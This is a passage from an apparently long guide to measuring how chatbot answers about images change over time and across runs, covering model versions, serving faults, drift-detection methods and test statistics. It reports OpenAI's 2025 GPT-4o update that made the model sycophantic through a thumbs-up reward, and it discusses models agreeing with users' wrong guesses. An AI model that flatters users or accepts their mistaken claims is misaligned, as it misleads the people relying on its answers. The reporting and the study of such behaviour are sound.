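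| What changes | How the answer might change | Does choosing a fixed model version prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model counts differently, or accepts a user's guess more readily | Yes |
| System prompt | A new request for brevity turns a row-by-row count into "About 20" | Only if the developer writes the whole prompt |
| Safety filter | The chatbot refuses because number plates are visible | No |
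| Reasoning effort | The model does less work before it answers | Only if the developer sets the effort |
| Routing between models | A smaller model answers at busy times or after the user reaches a limit | Usually, through the API |
| Numerical precision | Coarser rounding tips a near-tie from "23" to "21" | No |
| Serving fault | The software discards the most probable token | No |

Providers can save money by storing weights with fewer digits, which is called quantization. Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, publishes the format it uses for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Its competitor Groq also hosts the model but doesn't disclose its format, so a tester who compares the two hosts can't tell whether both run exactly the same version.

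### Aliases and snapshots

An *alias* is a name that the provider can point to a new version, while a *snapshot* is a dated, supposedly fixed version. For example, "gpt-5" names a product line and "gpt-5-2025-08-07" names a snapshot. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in 19 months, and software that used the name received each new version automatically. However, a name without a date isn't always an alias. According to Anthropic's documentation, its model names since Claude 4.6 refer to fixed versions even though they contain no date.

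Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offered names with a version or date, but only five documented a version that developers could keep. Two published a list of the snapshots their aliases currently stood for. Seven of the companies also had a chatbot app, and none disclosed which snapshot the app was using.

A snapshot fixes the weights, but other items in the table can still change. Microsoft's Azure service, for instance, applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the same GPT-5 model can refuse a photo on one service and describe it on the other. Snapshots also expire. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September.

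### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had decided by Sunday that the model was too eager to please. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

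Someone who uploaded the photo of the sloping bookshelf every day that week could therefore have used three different systems, all called GPT-4o: the old version, the new one, and the new one with a different system prompt. During the rollout and the withdrawal, two people who asked at the same moment could also have received different versions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and it released the update. It didn't actively announce the update because it expected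 the effect to be subtle.

OpenAI doesn't say how much more often the new version agreed with users, and it doesn't discuss images in its account. A set of photos with wrong guesses attached, like those in the section on users' opinions, might have revealed the change, but plain counting questions probably wouldn't have.

### Anthropic's faults in August 2025

A model can get worse without anyone deciding to update it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in its servers. The first began on 5 August, when 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 were misrouted to servers configured for very long inputs. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one person could get repeated poor answers while another noticed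 nothing.

The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third affected the step that picks the most probable tokens. Some calculations ran in BF16 and others in FP32, so two parts of the software could rank different tokens first, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list. Anthropic had worked around this problem since December 2024. Removing the workaround in August exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate search for the top tokens. The search sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

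Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, though outsiders can't check this claim. But batch size depends partly on traffic, so with the third fault, other people's requests could have accidentally made an answer much worse.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because they were too noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Suppose a chatbot counts the cars correctly in 70 of 100 photos on a normal server and in 50 on a wrong one. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, its expected score falls by less than 0.2 points. If 16 per cent do, it falls by 3.2 points, about the standard deviation of the daily scores in the previous section's example. Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, more than five weeks after the first fault began (status page *Model output quality*,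 2025).

### Two cases from 2026

In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company found three causes, all in the product around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays.
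- On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to clear Claude's older thinking once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quotes its explanation that a bug repeated this at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that, according to LeadDev, limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. This made the code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

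Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like general unreliability. Anthropic said its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. A tester who had sent the same programming tasks through the API would have found nothing wrong, because the three changes affected neither the API nor the weights.

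In the other case, OpenAI disclosed the change. On 29 October 2026, it replaced the version of GPT-6 Luna in free ChatGPT with one that gives shorter and less flattering answers, and kept the name. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, the average answer to a set of health questions became 12 per cent shorter and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. The new version also made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model OpenAI had offered in August. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, without figures.

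On a mental-health test, the score fell from 51.7 to 48.7, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old score was equally uncertain and the two errors were independent, the drop is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Paying users also receive Luna once they have used up their GPT-6 messages, so they could upload the same photo twice in an afternoon and get answers from two different models.

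### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to changing models by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025), the June versions did better on some tasks and worse on others. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June.

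Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite this as a change that happened without a new version. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that the two versions were openly different. The comparison shows what can happen to someone who uses an alias, but it isn't evidence that a snapshot changed.

Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that the study had treated a change in behaviour as a loss of ability. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, so even correct code would not run until the marks were removed. Strict scoring can mislead in the same way in an image test, as the section on wording explained.

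Chishti and colleagues also report a possible unannounced change. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day, but the next day the model's answer failed one of them. They suspect that Anthropic changed its infrastructure. However, they ran each prompt only three to five times, and the answers to some prompts passed in one run and failed in another, so ordinary variation is at least as likely an explanation.

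### Asking for one token, again and again

Running benchmarks regularly is an expensive way to monitor a model. DailyBench tested five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. In *model equality testing*, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed, the tester collects answers to the same prompts at two different times and counts the token positions at which pairs of answers differ. If answers from different times differ more than answers from the same time, the model has probably changed.

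Chauvin and colleagues' method, log-probability tracking, needs only one token per answer. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually between five and 20 of them. The method has four steps:

1. Send the prompt "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities. Do this ten times.
2. Repeat step 1 later, and average each token's log probability within each group of ten.
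3. Calculate how far apart the two sets of averages are.
4. Mix all 20 answers, split them at random into two groups of ten, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times. If random groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, the model or its serving has probably changed.

If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the earlier and later averages for token $i$, and there are $n$ tokens, the distance is

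$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|$$

Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −2.40 on Monday and −0.62, −1.05 and −2.37 on Friday. The differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, so $S$ is 0.10. If only three of 1,000 random splits give a distance that large, chance is a poor explanation. The random splits account for small fluctuations from rounding, because these occur in both groups.

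A prompt as unrelated as the letter "x" can be used to detect a change in the model. Most changes, such as further training, affect nearly all the model's weights, so they also slightly shift the scores for the first token after "x".

The team tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models and measured its success by AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct alarms against false alarms at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen comparison in which the model changed gets a larger distance than a randomly chosen one in which it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

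| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap widely, so log-probability tracking may not be much more accurate overall than the algebra test, but it is clearly cheaper. The 14 cents covers one request an hour, so a group of ten answers takes ten hours to collect.

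An AUC of 0.915 also allows many mistakes. An hourly monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year. The team therefore used a much stricter rule when they followed 189 endpoints (an endpoint is a model as one provider serves it) every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's answers with the next day's and counted a change only if $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. When $S$ is 1, the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule would have missed most small changes.

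They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a month-long study using one endpoint has about a 7 per cent chance of encountering one. Thirty-four of the changes affected models with public weights, which people might expect to stay the same. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none, which is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's API but isn't evidence about ChatGPT.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two did not reply to the team's questions, and two declined to give details. One of the two that declined, Nebius, did say it makes changes regularly.

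### Using near-ties as an alarm

Only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) propose B3IT, a method that needs only the output. It uses prompts for which the two most likely tokens are almost equally probable.

For two candidates whose scores differ by $g$, the softmax formula gives the leading one a probability of

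$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-g/T)}$$

In an exact tie, $g$ is zero and each token has a probability of 0.5 at any temperature. Suppose an update moves the scores apart by 0.05. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability of the leading token rises from 0.5 to 0.993, and a prompt that used to get either of two answers now almost always gets the same one. If the gap had been 1 before the update, a change of 0.05 would have had no visible effect, because the leading token was already chosen practically every time.

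In theory, exact ties should almost never happen. They occur in practice because the computer rounds the scores, and small differences on the server then determine the result. The method depends on this variation, which also causes trouble for testers working at temperature zero.

To use B3IT, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps five that don't always get the same first token. The tester then sends each of the five 50 more times to build a reference. To check for a change later, the tester sends each prompt three times and compares the answers with the reference by *total variation distance*. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's share in the reference and its share in the check, so 0 means identical shares and 1 means no answers in common. If the reference was "red" in 26 of 50 runs and "blue" in 24, and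 the model now answers only "blue", the distance is 0.52.

Three runs of one prompt are weak evidence, because all three would agree by chance about a quarter of the time. If the prompts are independent, the probability of this happening for all five is only about 0.1 per cent. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered copies of open models, at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also used only the output reached 0.88 at a cost of $67.

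The team then monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of the changes happened because the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

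B3IT may be harder to use on leading commercial models. The team tested it on cheap endpoints, and several recent models ignore or reject a temperature of zero. It also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

### A check with a fixed set of images

Neither method shows what changed or whether the answers got worse, and neither would detect a change that affects only images. If a provider starts shrinking photos more, the response to the letter "x" stays the same, but the decimal point on the cereal box may become unreadable. Chatbot apps also rarely show probabilities or let the user set the temperature. To detect changes in how a chatbot handles images, a tester therefore has to monitor its answers about images.

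To choose the photos, the tester could follow the idea behind B3IT and ask about 200 photos three times each, in new conversations with memory off, then keep 30 whose answers varied. A small change to the model is most likely to show on these photos. The tester could also add some for particular risks, such as the cereal box for resizing and the bookcase with the claim that it has six shelves for sycophancy. The reference answers must come from new runs, because photos picked for their varied answers will usually get less varied answers the next time.

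The tester then asks about every photo twice a day for five days, and repeats this a month later on the same weekdays and at the same hours. Suppose that for one photo the chatbot first counts 21 cars six times and 23 cars four times, and a month later counts 21 once and 23 nine times. The total variation distance between the two sets of answers is 0.5.

Two groups of runs can differ even when the model hasn't changed. If two answers are equally likely, two groups of ten runs will differ by about 0.18 on average. So instead of comparing the distance with zero, the tester averages it over all the photos and then shuffles the answers between the groups, as in log-probability tracking. Shuffling whole days is safer than shuffling single answers, because several answers from one day may have come from the same faulty server. Ten days can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. If nothing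 has changed, the chance that the real split has the largest distance is 1 in 126, or 0.8 per cent.

Accuracy should be scored separately from change. In the example, the chatbot changed and its accuracy rose from 40 to 90 per cent. Descriptions also need a different comparison. Dima and colleagues measure features of many texts, such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary, and test whether the distributions of those features have shifted. They use a stricter threshold when they test more features, to limit chance findings.

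The pattern of the changes can suggest where to look first:

| What changed | What to check |
|---|---|
| Only answers about small print | Image resizing and the detail setting |
| Only answers to questions with a wrong guess | The model version and the system prompt |
| The length of nearly all answers | The system prompt and the reasoning effort |
| Answers in the app, but not from a snapshot through the API | The product around the model |
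| Answers to text-only questions as well | Weights, precision and serving |

### What should providers disclose?

Testing would be easier if companies announced what they changed. Abraham and Bucknall scored the nine companies on 29 questions about disclosure, and on average they earned 44 per cent of the points. Eight kept a public changelog, but at most four used it to describe changes in the behaviour of existing models. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in its published safety tests. The closest example is the hosting company Replicate, which identifies each deployed model by a code computed from its contents, like a file checksum. One person did the scoring, though a second checked the evidence. A low score means that a company published little, but it doesn't prove that the company changed its models in secret.

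They propose three rules. A large change in ability or in what the model refuses would require a new safety evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation. A change to a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing, would require an entry in a log within a fixed period. They also want legal protection for independent testing in the public interest, because six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it.

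Providers have good reasons to change their systems often, such as fixing security holes, improving answers and making serving cheaper. They sometimes need to act quickly, as OpenAI did when it rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night. If OpenAI had had to repeat its safety evaluation first, people would have used the sycophantic version for longer. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to object to the cost, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility, and they admit that a company could tune its model to whichever test the rules relied on.

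These objections are stronger against compulsory re-evaluation than against the log. Under the third rule, OpenAI could have changed the prompt at once and recorded the change afterwards. With three dated entries, Claude Code's users could have avoided weeks of guessing about the lower effort and the new instruction, and could at least have found the release that contained the bug. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, and its report on the new GPT-6 Luna suggests that this is practical. But a company can't announce a fault it hasn't found. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic didn't know that it was sending requests to the wrong servers, and its users noticed the effects before its own tests detected them.

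## How should a reproducibility test be designed and scored?

Someone who gets two different answers about the same photo usually can't tell why, because several causes can act at once. A tester can separate these causes by deliberately changing each condition and comparing the results with runs in which nothing changes.

This section uses the car park photograph as its example, now with a delivery van in the back row, partly behind a tree. The tester asks a chatbot whether there is a van in the picture, and the correct answer is yes. The tester wants to know whether the chatbot's answer depends on the wording of the question, the user's stated opinion, the user's profile, the day or the model version.

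### Why one run per condition proves nothing

A tester who asks each version of a question only once can't know whether the wording affected the answer. Suppose the tester asks "Is a van visible in this picture?" and gets "yes", then asks "Does this picture contain any vans?" and gets "no". If the chatbot says "yes" to the first question in 60 per cent of runs, asking that same question twice gives two different answers 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

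Two matching answers prove just as little. If one wording gets "yes" in 95 per cent of runs and another in only 20 per cent, single runs of the two wordings will still match 23 per cent of the time.

A reproducibility test should run each model on each question more than once. *Reliability*, a Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter on testing AI systems, explains that if each model answers each question only once, a model's real weakness on one question looks the same as bad luck. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs per combination because random noise can't be estimated from single runs.

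Such a test is hard to repair afterwards. Garello, Giannini and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.1 Thinking to rate the quality of medical imaging studies, once each, and compared its ratings with those of experts. When other researchers raised the question of repeatability, the team replied that they could not work out the variation between runs in retrospect (*Reply to the Letter to the Editor*, 2026).

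Data that look like repeated runs may come from different prompts. In the data published with *MYOPIA* (2026), a study of models that classify images, the values in the field for repeated measurements stand for different wordings of the prompt. Anyone who treated them as identical repeats would mistake the effect of wording for random variation.

### The procedure

1. Save the image file, record its checksum, and send that exact file every time with the same detail setting.
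2. Decide what counts as the same answer before collecting any. For the van, each reply is "yes", "no", "unclear" or "refused". For a count, decide whether 22 and 23 match. For a description, list the facts that matter.
3. Send one request 20 times without changing anything. This shows how much the answers vary on their own.
4. Choose the conditions to test and combine each with all the others.
5. Send the requests in random order.
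6. Start a new conversation for every run, with memory off unless the test is about the user's profile.
7. For each run, log the full request, the full reply, the time, the model name and every setting.

Step 4 produces a *crossed design*. For example, five wordings, two opinion conditions (none stated, and "I don't think there's a van"), two profiles and two model versions give 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 combinations. Running each combination twice takes 80 requests, and repeating the set on three days takes 240.

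This is efficient because every request counts towards several comparisons. Half of the 240 requests contain the opinion and half don't, so all 240 help to measure its effect. They also all help to measure the effect of the wording.

A crossed design can also reveal effects that appear only when factors are combined. Suppose the opinion lowers the share of "yes" answers from 90 to 80 per cent when the profile is empty, but to 40 per cent when the profile says that the user manages the car park. A tester who changed one thing at a time, always starting from the plain request, would never try the opinion and that profile together.

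Sending the requests in random order protects against changes to the chatbot during the test. If the tester sent all the requests with one wording in the morning and all the requests with another in the afternoon, an update at lunchtime would look like an effect of the wording. The tester can't shuffle the days, but can repeat the whole set on each day and use the checks in the previous section if the results differ between days.

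Each altered request needs a control that is the same in every other way, such as the neutral follow-up in the section on users' opinions. The wordings also have to ask for the same thing in the same format. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows how much one faulty wording can affect the results. On MMLU, a text-only set of multiple-choice questions, four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent, and wording accounted for only 2.7 per cent of the variance of the average score. A fifth wording didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70 per cent.

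Messing left out the fifth wording, which is reasonable for a test of paraphrase. But real users also forget to specify a format, so a tester should report the resulting failures separately.

### How much of the variation comes from the wording?

Suppose the tester asks about the van in five wordings and runs each one 20 times. The table gives the share of "yes" answers, $p$, and two quantities calculated from $p$.

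| Wording | Share of "yes" ($p$) | Variance between its runs, $p(1-p)$ | Squared distance from the average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there a van in this picture?" | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0625 |
| "Does this picture show a van?" | 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.0400 |
| "Can you see a van in this picture?" | 0.85 | 0.1275 | 0.0225 |
| "Is a van visible in this picture?" | 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0.0100 |
| "Does this picture contain any vans?" | 0.20 | 0.1600 | 0.2500 |
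| Average | 0.70 | 0.133 | 0.077 |

If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance of all 100 answers is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. It splits exactly into the averages of the last two columns. With $K$ wordings, shares $p_k$ and an average share $\bar p$,

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{0.21} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)^2}_{0.077} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}_{0.133}$$

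The variance between wordings is 0.077, and the variance between runs of the same request is 0.133. The Tokyo team used the same idea to compare two meal photos.

The variance between wordings, 0.077, is slightly too high, because shares based on 20 runs would differ a little by chance even if the five wordings were equivalent. To correct it, the tester first multiplies 0.133 by 20/19, because a sample's variance tends to be slightly too low, and gets 0.14. Dividing 0.14 by the 20 runs gives 0.007, the amount that chance adds. Subtracting this from 0.077 leaves about 0.07.

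The *variance component* for wording, meaning the variation due to wording, is about a third of the total variation. The other two-thirds would remain if everyone used the same wording. Two runs disagree 28 per cent of the time when they use the same wording and 46 per cent of the time when they use different wordings.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) made the same comparison on text-only questions, scoring each answer as right or wrong. Answers to different wordings differed more often than repeated answers to one wording in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2 per cent across different wordings and 6.6 per cent across repeats of one wording.

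The component in the van example depends heavily on the last wording, without which the corrected figure would fall from 0.07 to about 0.01. That wording's low share is probably not due to chance, because a wording with a true share of 0.70 would almost never get only four "yes" answers in 20 runs. But five wordings are too few to estimate precisely how much wording matters in general, so the tester should also publish each wording's share.

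The calculation also treats these five wordings as the only ones of interest. If they are a sample of all the ways people might ask, the tester should divide the sum of squared distances by four instead of five, which raises the corrected component to about 0.09.

### Several images and several factors

One photo can't show how a chatbot handles photos in general. When the tester adds more photos, some with a van and some without, it makes sense to score each answer as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. For images ($i$), wordings ($w$) and days ($d$), the variance of a single answer then has seven parts:

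$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_w + \sigma^2_d + \sigma^2_{iw} + \sigma^2_{id} + \sigma^2_{wd} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}$$

The term $\sigma^2_i$ is large if some photos are much harder than others. The term $\sigma^2_{iw}$ is large if a wording works well for some photos and badly for others, and the other paired terms have similar meanings. The last term contains the variation between identical runs, plus any three-way effects left out of the formula. Statistical software can estimate all these terms from the log by fitting a *mixed model*.

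The tester can then predict how precise a planned test would be. With $n_i$ images, $n_w$ wordings, $n_d$ days and $n_r$ runs of each combination, the variance of the average score is

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_w}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_d}{n_d} + \frac{\sigma^2_{iw}}{n_i n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_{id}}{n_i n_d} + \frac{\sigma^2_{wd}}{n_w n_d} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n_i n_w n_d n_r}$$

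Suppose a pilot study finds variance components of 0.08 for images, 0.005 for wording, 0.03 for the two in combination, 0.10 for runs and almost zero for days, and the tester can make 400 requests. Using 20 photos, one wording and 20 runs of each photo gives a standard error of 10.4 percentage points. Using 40 photos, five wordings and two runs of each combination gives 5.8 points for the same number of requests. The extra runs in the first plan reduce only the run-to-run variance, which contributes the least to that plan's error.

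The tester chooses opinions, profiles and model versions deliberately, so they don't belong in this formula as random samples. Messing likewise treats questions and wordings as samples but models and temperatures as fixed choices. For a fixed choice, the useful result is the difference it makes, such as how much accuracy falls when the user says there is no van.

The right error margin also depends on what the tester wants to claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the tester cares only about these 40 photos, their difficulty isn't a source of error, and the term $\sigma^2_i/n_i$ drops out.

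Models can have similar average scores on two sets of questions but differ in how consistently they answer each question. NIST describes two sets of text questions on which a group of models averaged about 83 per cent. On the set about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the set about logical fallacies, more of the variation came from repeated attempts at the same question.

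### How many runs are enough?

If all the runs give the same answer, the tester may conclude that the chatbot never gives another. But a chatbot that gives a different answer with probability $q$ will still give $n$ identical answers in a row with probability $(1-q)^n$. The highest value of $q$ that the tester can't exclude at the 95 per cent level is therefore

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Identical answers in a row | Highest rate of differing answers not excluded |
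|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Many medical studies use three repeats, but a chatbot can give the same answer three times even if it usually gives a different one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) uses ten repeats and calls a model sure of its answer if at least nine are the same. This test is stricter but still lenient, since an answer that appears in only 80 per cent of runs would pass 38 per cent of the time.

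Averages need a different calculation. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) had a model rate one image 5,000 times and then drew random subsets of the ratings. The error of the average fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of ratings averaged, and the paper judged about 50 runs to be enough. At 50 runs, the error is about 14 per cent of the spread of single ratings. However, the error keeps falling as runs are added, with no natural stopping point, and 200 runs would halve it.

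It is better to choose the number of runs based on the size of the difference that matters. If the chatbot says "yes" in about 70 per cent of runs, the tester needs around 330 runs per wording to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two wordings on one photo. With 20 runs per wording, even the gap between 85 and 60 per cent in the worked example is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

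When a score is averaged over many images, extra runs of each image soon stop helping. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this limit in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* with 16 models, 99 programming problems, two prompts and five runs of each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 per cent of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14 per cent for the median model, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems.

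Zhou and colleagues also worked out how to divide a budget. If $c_{\text{image}}$ is the cost of preparing an image, $c_{\text{run}}$ the cost of a run, $\sigma^2_b$ the variance between images and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ the variance between runs, the best number of runs per image is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{\sigma^2_b} \times \frac{c_{\text{image}}}{c_{\text{run}}}}$$

In the study's data, the ratio of the variances was about 0.28. At that ratio, five runs per image are best if preparing an image costs as much as 88 runs. The study used a low temperature of 0.3, so a chatbot that samples more freely would justify more runs. Its advice applies to measuring accuracy. A tester who wants to measure repeatability itself, or find rare errors, has to repeat the same request much more often.

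Whatever the aim, the best first step is a pilot. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem give a usable estimate of the components. In Messing's test of chatbot safety, using three wordings and three automated judges cut the standard error by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost of the simplest plan. Using five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the cost of the simplest plan.

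### Which score suits which answer?

| Type of answer | Suitable score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no or category, one image | Share of matching pairs (exact agreement) | Guesses also match |
| Yes/no or category, many images | Kappa | Can be near zero if almost all answers are the same |
| Ordered grade, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa | Depends on how much each size of error counts |
| Count or amount, one image | Standard deviation or coefficient of variation | The coefficient misleads when the average is near zero |
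| Count or amount, many images | Intraclass correlation | Depends on how much the images differ |
| Description | Checklist of facts, or semantic similarity | Similar sentences can contradict each other |

The share of matching pairs is the pairwise agreement from the section on wording, calculated across runs instead of wordings. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) calculates it from five runs of each request, which give ten pairs.

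The coefficient of variation works well for estimates of the carbohydrate in a meal but badly for small counts. If the chatbot counts no vans in half of its runs and one van in the other half, the coefficient is 100 per cent, although the counts never differ by more than one.

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between images:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between images}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between images}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within images}}}$$

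Suppose a model's repeated estimates of the carbohydrates in any one meal have a standard deviation of 5 g. If the average estimates for different meals have a standard deviation of 20 g, the ICC is 400/425 = 0.94. If the meals are more alike and the standard deviation of their averages is only 5 g, the ICC is 25/50 = 0.50, although the model is just as consistent. *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines* reports a similar problem with human raters, whose ICCs were only 0.34 to 0.44, largely because nearly all the answers scored close to the top of a five-point scale.

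The ICC also has several versions. If every estimate is exactly 10 g higher on the second day, a version that measures consistency can still give a perfect score, while one that measures absolute agreement counts the shift as an error. Garello and colleagues chose absolute agreement so that systematic differences would count, and a reproducibility test should normally do the same.

Scores for free text depend on the type of question too. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) gave DeepSeek the same scientific paper and the same 44 questions eight times, each time in a new conversation. The average similarity between runs was 0.664, where 1 means identical. It was higher (0.750) for questions about what data the paper used and lower for questions that asked for explanations. If two chatbots are given different mixes of questions, their similarity scores aren't comparable.

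### When kappa is near zero but most runs agree

*Kappa* corrects agreement for chance in the same way as the rescaled score that Schmalfuss and colleagues used, so 1 again means perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance. The difference is that it works out chance agreement from how often each answer occurs. If $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ is the share expected from chance, then

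$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found values near zero for answers that mostly agreed. They had two models each rewrite 215 written ultrasound reports in a standard structure three times, without the images. Radiologists gave each result one of three grades: structured, partially structured, and unstructured or erroneous.

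All three runs got the same grade for 81.4 per cent of reports with DeepSeek-R1 and 84.2 per cent with GPT-4. Yet weighted kappa, in a version for more than two runs, was only 0.138 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.005 for GPT-4. The reason is that almost every output was structured, so chance alone would produce very high agreement. Two invented sets of 100 reports, with two runs each, show the effect:

| | Both runs good | One good, one faulty | Both runs faulty | Agreement | Kappa |
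|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults are rare | 92 | 8 | 0 | 92% | −0.04 |
| Faults are common | 46 | 8 | 46 | 92% | 0.84 |

In the first row, each run gives a good result for 96 of the 100 reports, so chance agreement is $0.96^2 + 0.04^2 = 0.923$, slightly more than the observed 0.92. In the second row, chance agreement is only 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the plain agreement rates are more meaningful here, and they are right for a doctor who wants to know how often a second run would look the same. But the low kappa is also useful, because it shows that when one run of a report was faulty, the other runs of that report were hardly more likely to be faulty than runs of any other report. The faults were therefore mostly random, and a second attempt would usually have fixed them. A tester should report both figures and the number of answers in each category.

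### Separating meaning from the model's internal uncertainty

Two runs can give the same answer even though the model was close to choosing another. The 2025 framework by Shyr and colleagues therefore measures repeatability in two ways. The first, *semantic repeatability*, compares the meanings of the answers. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and equals $(\bar c + 1)/2$, where $\bar c$ is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of every pair of answers.

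*Internal repeatability* uses the probabilities behind each token. At every step, the team took the $k$ most likely tokens (30 in their study) and calculated the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log_2 p_v$$

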